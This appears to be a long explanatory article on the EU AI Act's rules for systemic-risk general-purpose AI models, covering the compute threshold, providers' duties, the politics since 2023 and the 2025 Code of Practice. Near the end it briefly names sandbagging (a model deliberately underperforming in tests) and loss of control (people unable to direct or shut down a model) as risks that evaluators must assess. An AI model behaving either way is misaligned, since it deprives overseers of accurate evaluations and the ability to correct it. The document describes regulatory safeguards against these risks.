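# The EU AI Act's Rules for Systemic-Risk AI Models in European Politics since 2024

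## What the EU's systemic-risk rules for AI models require

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral. The Act classifies the most capable GPAI models as carrying "systemic risk", and their providers must meet safety and security requirements beyond those that apply to all GPAI providers. A "provider" under the Act is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

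These rules for AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. By then European politics had turned to cutting the cost of EU law for companies. In July 2026 an amending law, the AI Omnibus, delayed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI by twelve to sixteen months but did not change the dates of the rules for models.

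### Systems and models

Under the Act, a model is a component. The European Commission explains in its published Q&A on the law that a model becomes an AI system once someone adds other components, such as a user interface. If a software firm pays for access to a large language model and uses it to build a tool that sorts job applications, the firm is the provider of an AI system, while the language model's developer is the provider of a GPAI model and has different duties.

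The rules for AI systems depend on what the system does. The strictest are outright bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including bans on social scoring, emotion recognition in the workplace and, since 2 December 2026, apps that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The next strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as tools that sort job applications, credit scoring and the AI components of robot-assisted surgery. Their providers must run a risk management system, keep logs, maintain the quality of their data and provide for human oversight. Lighter transparency rules require people to be told when they are talking to a chatbot and deepfakes to be labelled. All other systems carry no duties, and when the Commission drafted the law, it expected about 85% of AI systems to fall into this group.

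The rules for models take almost no account of purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service last updated in October 2026, summarises the Act as regulating systems by risk and models by capability. A fairly crude CV-sorter can therefore be a high-risk system, while a frontier model brings systemic-risk duties even if nobody has yet put it to a sensitive use. The two sets of rules connect in the supply chain. The firm with the CV-sorter needs information about the underlying model that only the model's developer can provide, and Chapter V requires the developer to pass it on.

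National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models. It does this through its AI Office, which it created for this work.

### What counts as systemic risk

The Act defines a GPAI model by its "significant generality", which is hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model can also qualify without meeting both criteria, or meet both and still fall outside the rules. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not covered even at 10^24 operations, because it does only one thing. The guidelines are not binding, since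 only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has committed to basing its enforcement on them.

Systemic-risk models are a subset of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) repeats the examples from the Act's preamble: lower barriers to making chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and large-scale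 discrimination or disinformation.

Whether a model counts as a systemic risk depends mostly on whether it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission says in its guidelines that it does not take the phrase to mean a fixed level and expects the required level to rise as models improve. A model could therefore be at the frontier one year and well below it two years later without having become any less dangerous. That is a slightly odd result for a safety law, though it does keep the class of systemic-risk models small.

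### The compute threshold

Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because there is no agreed test for high-impact capabilities, the article presumes that a model has them once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds a compute threshold of 10^25 operations.

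A provider can estimate where a model falls with one line of arithmetic. For large language models of the usual design, the European Commission accepts the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training computation, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). The 6 comes from the way training works. Processing one token costs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the network to correct the parameters costs about four more.

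Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. These are the published sizes of two models in Meta's Llama 3 family, from 2024, so one model in the family was above the threshold and another was below it. With 15 trillion tokens, a model crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

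The guidelines also allow providers to estimate compute from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. In one example, the Commission uses an Nvidia H100 chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take a little over three weeks to perform 10^25 operations.

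The Act counts cumulative computation, not only the first large training run. The total includes fine-tuning. It also includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, even samples the developer later discards, unless the data are publicly accessible. The 70-billion-parameter model above would cross the threshold if later training and data generation added 59% to its original computation, so the Commission expects providers below the threshold to keep counting. Safety testing and failed experiments do not count. The exclusion for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is more consequential. The developer need not include the computation that trained the larger model, so a distilled model can gain much of its capability from computation that is missing from its total.

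The Commission concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy for capability, but it is practical because a developer knows the figure, or can estimate it within the 30% margin of error that the guidelines allow, before the model exists and can be tested. However, the threshold is a fixed number, while the definition of high-impact capabilities changes as the most advanced models improve. Article 51 obliges the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

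### Notification, contest and designation

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The second condition often applies first, because companies allocate computing power for large training runs in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the amount of computation before a run starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25. The notification must state the amount to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it.

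The threshold creates a presumption that the provider can contest. Along with its notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The most natural argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which the provider can support with actual or forecast benchmark results. A company that trains a model with slightly more than 10^25 operations when the leaders are far ahead seems to have a real case. The guidelines indirectly support this, since the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold.

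The procedure still favours the regulator, because the provider bears the burden of proof and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The provider's duties continue while it contests the presumption. The Commission also will not consider the argument that a provider's safeguards have already removed the risk. It considers a model with good safeguards to be a systemic-risk model still, and the safeguards to be part of how the provider complies. If the Commission accepts the provider's case, the extra duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

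The Commission can also designate models that fall below the computation threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its data, and its training computation or a proxy such as cost or energy use. They also cover the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, its level of autonomy and the tools it can use. The last two criteria are the model's market impact, which is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and its number of registered end-users.

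Designation is therefore the obvious way to cover a distilled model that has strong capabilities but used modest training computation. It takes more work from the Commission than the threshold does, though, because the Commission has to justify each designation individually. A provider can request a reassessment no earlier than six months after designation, and must give new reasons. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

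### The basic duties and the four extra ones

Every GPAI provider, with or without systemic risk, has four duties under Article 53:

- to keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its test results, and to hand it to the AI Office on request;
- to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
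- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- to publish a summary of the content used for training.

These duties also apply to a company outside the EU that offers a model there, even free of charge as part of a commercial activity, and the company must normally appoint a representative inside the EU. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually does not take on these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, it becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that threshold would be nearly 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

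Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, on the reasoning that their openness already supplies much of the information. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developer of an open model above the threshold must meet all the duties. This may be difficult, because nobody can recall a model once other people have downloaded its parameters.

Article 55 adds four duties that apply only to systemic-risk models. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". Finally, it must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity,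 which in practice mainly means preventing theft of the model's parameters.

The second of these duties is the broadest. It covers risks from a model's development, release and use, and the European Commission interprets it as applying throughout the model's life, from the start of the large training run. Later versions that the same provider makes from that run count as the same model, so an update does not restart the process, but the provider cannot rely on a single round of testing before release.

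Article 55 sets out the four duties in only a few lines. It sets no level of risk above which a model may not go on sale, names no particular tests, and requires no licence or official approval before release. A provider has to decide what an "adequate" level of protection is and be able to defend that decision. It can do so by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that turns the duties into specific measures, or by showing the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. A formal European standard would offer more, because a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. As of October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies for one on GPAI models, according to the European Parliament.

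### The original timetable

The Act set different starting dates for different rules. It set an early date for the duties on GPAI models because, according to its preamble, these models were advancing and spreading quickly. The high-risk rules had a later date and also needed more preparation from others: technical standards, national authorities, and bodies able to certify products. Much of this came late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. The preamble to the AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites the late standards and slow national progress as reasons for amending the Act.

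| Rules | Original date | After the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged; a ninth prohibition from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of GPAI providers, including systemic-risk duties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce the model rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk rules for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
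| Compliance of GPAI models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amending law changed little in Chapter V. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it amends one paragraph of Article 56, on how the Commission assesses codes of practice, and leaves Articles 51 to 55 as they were adopted in 2024.

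Between August 2025 and August 2026 the duties were legally binding, but the Commission had no power to enforce them. During that year it invited providers to talk to the AI Office and promised to treat signatories of the Code of Practice as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out every commitment immediately. Providers already training a systemic-risk model were still supposed to notify the Commission within two weeks of 2 August 2025.

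Older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies this grace period to models "throughout their entire lifecycle" and counts later versions from the same training run as the same model. A provider that keeps improving a model first sold in the EU in June 2025, for example, can apparently keep the 2027 deadline for the improved versions. A model from a new large training run does not get the extra time.

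### Who can enforce or change the rules

The Commission enforces the model rules through the AI Office and can impose fines. It also proposes EU laws, so any bill to amend the Act starts there. It can change some details by itself, including the compute threshold, through "delegated acts", a kind of secondary legislation that either the Parliament or the Council can block.

Both those bodies must agree on an identical text to change the Act itself. The European Parliament has 720 directly elected members, who sit in political groups rather than by country. Eight groups formed after the election of June 2024. The largest is the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). The Socialists and Democrats (S&D) are the main centre-left group, and the liberals of Renew Europe sit between them and the EPP. The Greens/European Free Alliance are on the left, and The Left is further left. The national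 conservatives of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) sit to the right of the EPP, the nationalist Patriots for Europe are further right, and the small Europe of Sovereign Nations group is furthest right.

No group has a majority in the European Parliament. The EPP can usually form one with the Socialists and the liberals, but since 2024 it and the groups on its right have also had enough seats to pass a text, so it can choose its partners on any law about the burden of regulation.

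The Council of the EU brings together ministers from the 27 member states. It decides on laws like this one by qualified majority, which takes 15 states representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so a few large countries can block a text if one more joins them. Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council normally agree on the wording, with the Commission present, before each side votes. The Parliament adopted its position on the AI Omnibus on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June.

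## From the 2023 compromise to the competitiveness agenda

The European Commission's original proposal for the Act, from April 2021, had no rules for models. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, describes a framework built around AI systems, in which each provider was responsible for its own system. Such a law regulates products according to their purpose, but the models behind chatbots have no single purpose. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that this made the models hard to place in any of the Act's risk categories.

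National governments were the first to try to regulate general-purpose AI through the Act. In *General Approach on AI Act*, the Council of the EU (2022) announced a position that added "general purpose AI systems" to the text. Some of the high-risk requirements would apply to any such system that could become part of a high-risk product. The Commission would choose the requirements in a later act, after a consultation and an impact assessment. This extended the existing rules for systems but did not yet create separate rules for models. Even so, the employers' federation BusinessEurope complained that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". Opponents of the model rules have used versions of that argument ever since.

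*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) attributes these additions to a "ChatGPT frenzy", but that could explain only the Parliament's. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was too little time for EU governments to negotiate a common text in response.

By the time the Parliament voted on its own version of the AI Act, in June 2023, ChatGPT had drawn an estimated 100 million monthly users. The Parliament added a category of "foundation models", the usual term at the time for large models that others adapt to many tasks. Their developers would have to look for risks, test the models and document them, regardless of the final use. Gstrein and colleagues cite Kai Zenner, adviser to the German centre-right member Axel Voss, who explained that the Parliament wanted to cover the whole chain from developer to user. In his account,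 a flaw such as a language bias is best dealt with early, before other companies build on the model.

### The Franco-German-Italian paper

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the final text in autumn 2023. By October they were discussing a tiered approach, with stricter duties for some models than for others. Google (2023) argued in a paper on that approach that the technical solutions were still "nascent and experimental" and that rules should therefore remain voluntary.

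In November France, Germany and Italy moved most of the way towards that position. They circulated a joint paper supporting "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to a Reuters report in Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* describes this as a code that companies could choose to sign and that would bind those that did. There would be no sanctions at first, but developers would have to publish model cards, short documents with basic information about a model.

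The three governments justified this by arguing that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems and not in "the technology itself", according to their paper as quoted by TechInformed. On that view, the Act should regulate a company that uses a model to sort job applications, but not the model's developer. They also opposed "un-tested norms", a fair description of any binding duty on foundation models in 2023, since no regulator had yet enforced one.

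They also had industrial reasons. France had Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded that spring, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg. Both companies were building foundation models with far less money than their American rivals, and both pressed for lighter rules. Their governments feared that fixed compliance costs would be hardest on companies still trying to catch up. Italy had no comparable developer, so it probably had a more general interest in keeping a European AI industry possible.

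Critics objected that a code without outside checks or penalties would be only a statement of good intentions. On 28 November a group of AI experts sent the German government a letter of concern. A rule that applies only to the use of a model also puts the duty on firms that build products on someone else's model. These firms may be unable to fulfil it, because they cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. Europe had many more of them than developers of foundation models, so European industry had interests on both sides, although the developers were easier to name and had the attention of the French and German governments.

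### The two-tier compromise

The last round of talks began on 6 December 2023 and took more than 37 hours of negotiation. According to Agence Europe, a news service that covers the EU institutions, the negotiators settled the rules for AI models in the first 22 hours, and the Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". The second part covered police use of facial recognition and national security, and there the Council won several exemptions from the bans that the Parliament wanted.

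The compromise put all GPAI models under transparency duties and added safety duties for those with systemic risk. In Breton (2023), *Statement by Commissioner Breton*, Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, called this a "two-tier approach", designed to avoid excessive burden while making developers share information with the firms that build on their models. It gave the three governments part of what they had asked for:

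| The joint paper of November 2023 | The compromise |
|---|---|
| Codes of conduct in place of binding duties | Binding duties, with codes as one way to meet them |
| The same code for large and small developers | Light duties for all, and safety duties only for systemic-risk models |
| No sanctions at first | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Regulate the application and not the technology | Separate duties for the developers of models, whatever the use |

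The negotiators kept codes of practice because they expected formal technical standards to take time. The European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, says that members insisted on letting providers of systemic-risk models rely on codes until standards were available. The 2025 Code of Practice stems from that provision. Unlike under the joint paper's proposal, a company that refuses to sign still has the legal duties. The governments came closer to their aim on sanctions than the table suggests, because the final law delayed the Commission's power to impose fines until a year after the duties began.

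The compute threshold was the most valuable part of the compromise for Mistral and Aleph Alpha. It was set high, at 10^25 operations. Bruegel, a Brussels economics institute, wrote in *The European Union AI Act* (March 2024) that no available model had reached it, but that models released later that year probably would. Bruegel may have been wrong about the largest American models, whose developers did not publish their training computation. Smaller European developers could still expect to begin in the lower tier and take on the safety duties only if they caught up with the leaders.

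Sawt Beirut International's *Europe agrees landmark AI regulation deal* reports criticism from Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, director general of the business lobby DigitalEurope. She said its members had supported rules based on the uses of AI, and that the "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" had reversed that approach. She was right that the principle had changed, because the Act now regulated a technology as well as its uses. The three governments accepted this in return for a narrow upper tier. The Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed on 21 May.

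### The 2024 election and Draghi's report

Voters elected a new Parliament in June 2024, less than three weeks after the Council approved the AI Act. When the political groups formed in July, the EPP had 188 seats. An absolute majority required 361, which the EPP could reach either with the Socialists and the liberals (401 seats) or with the three groups to its right (375). Brando Benifei, a Socialist, and Dragoș Tudorache, a liberal, had led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. The EPP could now threaten to pass a text without either of their groups.

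But this was not certain to happen. The Act could not have won its 523 votes in March without the EPP, and some in the party, such as Voss, wanted stronger AI law in some areas.

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former president of the European Central Bank, made the main argument for cutting back EU law. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked him in September 2023 for a report on Europe's economic future, and he presented it a year later. ANSA's *AI opens window of opportunities for EU* (2024) summarises the choice he offered as reversing course or "a slow agony".

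Most of what Draghi wrote about AI concerns money, computing power and skills. *The future of European competitiveness* (Draghi, 2024) reports that 73% of the foundation models developed since 2017 came from the US and 15% from China. Venture capital investment in AI in 2023 was an estimated $8 billion in the EU and $68 billion in the US. He names Mistral and Aleph Alpha as companies that need large investment to compete and cannot raise it in Europe. On his figures, regulation is only one cause of the gap, and probably not the largest.

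Draghi's report discusses the AI Act in two places, with rather different emphasis. In the main report, Draghi counts about 100 EU laws on technology and over 270 regulators of digital networks, and objects to laws that dictate business practices in advance to avert possible harm. As an example, he cites the Act's extra requirements for models above a computing-power threshold "which some state-of-the-art models already exceed". Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in July 2024, had certainly exceeded it by then.

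In the longer companion volume, he calls the aims of the Act and of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, "commendable", but criticises the two laws' complexity and overlaps. He sees an "unavoidable trade-off" between stronger safeguards in advance and lighter rules that attract investment. He proposes modest changes: simpler rules, especially for small firms, harmonised "sandboxes" in which companies can experiment under supervision, and a fast review of the main AI laws, for instance every three years. He does not ask the EU to repeal the model rules or raise the threshold.

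The example also fits poorly with Draghi's argument that only large and often foreign companies can afford to comply with EU technology law. Training a model past the threshold takes thousands of advanced chips, so small companies don't cross it unintentionally. The safety duties therefore fall mainly on the large foreign companies that he says can bear the cost. His argument holds better for a company like Mistral, which would take on the extra duties just as it caught up with richer rivals.

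Von der Leyen, whom the Parliament had re-elected in July 2024, made the report the basis of her second term. According to the European Commission, many of its recommendations went into her political guidelines and her instructions to each commissioner. In January 2025 the Commission published the Competitiveness Compass, its plan for the next five years. To simplify regulation, the Commission aimed to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% for all companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones. The law firm Hogan Lovells read the plan as an attempt to lighten regulation while keeping "appropriate safeguards", and contrasted it with the trend towards deregulation outside the EU.

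### The AI Liability Directive and the Paris summit

The first AI law the EU dropped was the AI Liability Directive, which it had not yet adopted. The Commission had proposed it in September 2022 to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. In an ordinary claim, the victim has to prove fault, damage and a causal link between them, but the company holds most of the evidence. The directive offered two remedies, which Cristina Frattone sets out in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). A court could have ordered the company to disclose technical documents once the victim showed that the claim was plausible. If the victim then proved fault and damage, the court could have presumed the causal link, and the company would have had to disprove it.

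On 11 February 2025 the Commission adopted a work programme that listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes the Commission's reason as "No foreseeable agreement". The Commission said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach.

Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that diplomats had been indifferent from the start, and that some questioned the need for the directive because the EU was extending its Product Liability Directive to software. Industry groups welcomed the withdrawal. Voss, who was steering the proposal through the Parliament, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", according to Kroet (2025). He also accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech", according to the law firm Wiggin.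 Civil society organisations protested in an open letter, and the coordinators of the Parliament's Internal Market committee voted to keep working on the subject, though its members disagreed about the directive's value.

The critics had good reason to dispute that other laws were enough. As Frattone explains, the revised Product Liability Directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or violations of personality rights. A manufacturer can also escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale. But the proposal also had weaknesses, including vague conditions for the presumption, and Frattone thinks its prospects were already poor.

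Under the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, courts could have used the Act's duties to judge whether a developer had been careful, which would have given companies a second reason to comply with the model rules. Victims can still sue under national law, but without the help in obtaining evidence that the directive promised. Enforcement of the model rules therefore depends more heavily on the Commission.

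The Commission announced its withdrawal of the AI liability directive on the second day of the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments and AI companies that France co-chaired with India. US Vice-President JD Vance warned in a speech there on 11 February that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. He named the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as burdens on American companies. The headline *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) linked the two events, and many readers took the withdrawal as a concession.

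The evidence for that is mostly the timing. In October 2026, when members of the Parliament were calling for the directive's return, a commissioner repeated the Commission's explanation that there had been "big reluctance by the Council" (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). But governments had been just as reluctant in July 2024, when the Commission sent them an updated version of the proposal, and Voss had only started work on it in the Parliament that February. The Council's attitude explains why the directive was easy to drop, but by February 2025 the Commission had also become less willing to keep pushing for it. The competitiveness agenda explains that change at least as well as one speech in Paris does.

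### The outlook for the model rules in early 2025

In early 2025, close observers had reason to expect some loosening of the AI Act. A guide for start-ups from the venture capital firm Balderton listed the Act among the digital laws "set to be streamlined". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI safety write, was titled *Draghi's report signal a less safety-focused European Union*.

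The model rules would have looked more politically vulnerable than the Act's high-risk rules. They were added late, and France, Germany and Italy had opposed making them binding. Draghi had used them as his example of excessive caution, and most of the companies they affected were American, at a time when the US government was attacking European regulation. The high-risk rules had been in the Commission's original proposal, and they regulated uses of AI, as the three governments' 2023 joint paper had said the Act should.

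An outright repeal would still have seemed unlikely. The Commission could drop the liability proposal on its own, but it needed the Parliament and the Council to change the Act, and the duties on models were due to apply within six months. The Code of Practice, which independent experts were still drafting, offered a quicker way to lighten those duties. ITIF, a Washington think tank critical of the Act, had already asked the AI Office in *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024) to develop the codes with industry and keep them technically feasible. The reasonable forecast was that the model rules would start on time with a weak code, and that any later amendment would probably target those rules first. In September 2025, however, Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules instead and, as Euronews (2025) noted, did not criticise the codes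 of practice.

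## The Code of Practice and the first campaign for a pause, 2024 to August 2025

The Code of Practice supplies most of the practical content of the systemic-risk duties, so opponents of the model rules lobbied in 2025 for a weaker Code, a change that needed no vote in the Parliament. They also asked the Commission to postpone the duties. The Code became shorter and left more to the companies, but it kept most of its main requirements, and the duties began on the original date.

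### Thirteen experts and a late text

In autumn 2024 the AI Office appointed 13 outside experts to write the Code, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. According to the opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Office chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, including a lack of financial interests.

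One working group covered transparency and copyright, which concern all GPAI providers. The other three dealt only with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, chaired the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch liberal member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on company governance.

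The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that over 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the Code. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336. The chairs also held separate workshops with model providers, giving the companies the Code would bind a channel that other participants lacked.

The timetable was tight. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, and the European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) closed two weeks later. A second draft followed on 19 December, in which the chairs warned that they might simply not have got round to the passages they left unchanged. The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May for the finished Code, but the chairs delivered it on 10 July. Andrews (2025) pointed out in *European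 Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that this left companies about three weeks before the duties applied.

### What the drafters cut and what they kept

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) was more prescriptive than any other version about how to measure compliance. It attached "key performance indicators" to many measures. One would have required companies to re-run, every six months, all the evaluations relevant to their highest risk level and half of those relevant to lower levels. The chairs dropped every indicator in the third draft and told readers not to expect them back.

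| | Second draft, December 2024 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments on systemic risk | 19 | 10 |
| Performance indicators | Yes, many with a target of 100% | None |
| Risk levels | Where possible, on a fixed scale comparable across companies | Each company defines its own |
| Checks during training | At set milestones, such as every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute | At trigger points that the company chooses and justifies |
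| Whistleblowers | A separate commitment | Examples within a measure on "healthy risk culture" |
| Information for the public | A separate commitment | Summaries, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

Much of the drop from 19 commitments to 10 came from merging them. I would consider the loss of a common scale more important, but the second draft had already qualified that scale with "where possible".

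Without such a scale, two companies can reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models, and the AI Office has no agreed measure for comparing them.

Some cuts were better justified. The first draft would have required a company's report to the AI Office to match what it used for its own decisions. Respondents warned that legal departments might then insist on approving research into a model's risks before it began. The chairs dropped the requirement and instead asked for the reasoning behind the decision to release a model.

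The list of risks that every company must assess caused the sharpest dispute. The first draft had six: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft moved automated research off the mandatory list and made it a capability for companies to consider when they analyse other risks. The third draft took discrimination off the list too.

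The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, objected within a week. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act expressly includes harm to fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk and mentions discrimination and privacy in its preamble. On 25 March members of the Parliament who had negotiated the Act made a similar complaint to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Carme Artigas, who had led the Council's side of the negotiations for Spain, joined them. They called it "dangerous" and "undemocratic" to narrow an agreed law through a code, and wanted the assessment of risks to rights and democracy to remain mandatory.

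Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, disliked the list for another reason. It argued in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, that companies should concentrate on more immediate concerns and not try to predict the technology years ahead.

The final text gives the rights advocates part of what they wanted. Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination and privacy, when they list possible systemic risks. They may then drop any risk that does not meet the Act's definition, which covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination will often fall outside that definition, since weak models can discriminate as much as strong ones. The drafters had a respectable legal argument for this choice, but it lets companies deal with most rights risks in a few paragraphs.

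External evaluation fared better. The second draft had a separate commitment on it and referred to external evaluators "where appropriate". The final chapter moves the subject to an appendix but makes external evaluation the default, with two exceptions.

### The Safety and Security chapter, step by step

The final chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), applies only to systemic-risk models. A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce risks, who in the company is responsible, and which safeguards it would need at each level of risk. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The company must give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of its approval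 and reassess it at least once a year.

Next, the company identifies the risks of the particular model. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe this as a two-track process. On one track the company looks for systemic risks of its own model, drawing on the broad categories that include fundamental rights. On the other it must assess four specified risks, whatever it finds elsewhere:

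- **CBRN:** the model makes it much easier to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or increases the harm they could do.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

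For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number or a verbal rating such as "moderate". Testers must bring out the model's full abilities, using at least the skill and tools of a plausible attacker. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms during a test. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

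Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the company searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and must not bring any materially different risk. A model on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference without the chapter's full assessment, provided the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

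The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one it has not yet reached. For biological weapons, a company might set one tier at helping a biology graduate follow published methods and a higher one at helping experts design a new pathogen. It must leave a safety margin because tests can miss abilities and users can bypass safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, it may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced them and repeated the assessment.

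This commitment is stronger than anything Article 55 spells out, and it applies before a model goes on sale. But the company sets the tiers, runs most of the tests and judges the result. A signatory with lax criteria could follow the procedure closely and still release a dangerous model, unless the AI Office challenged the criteria.

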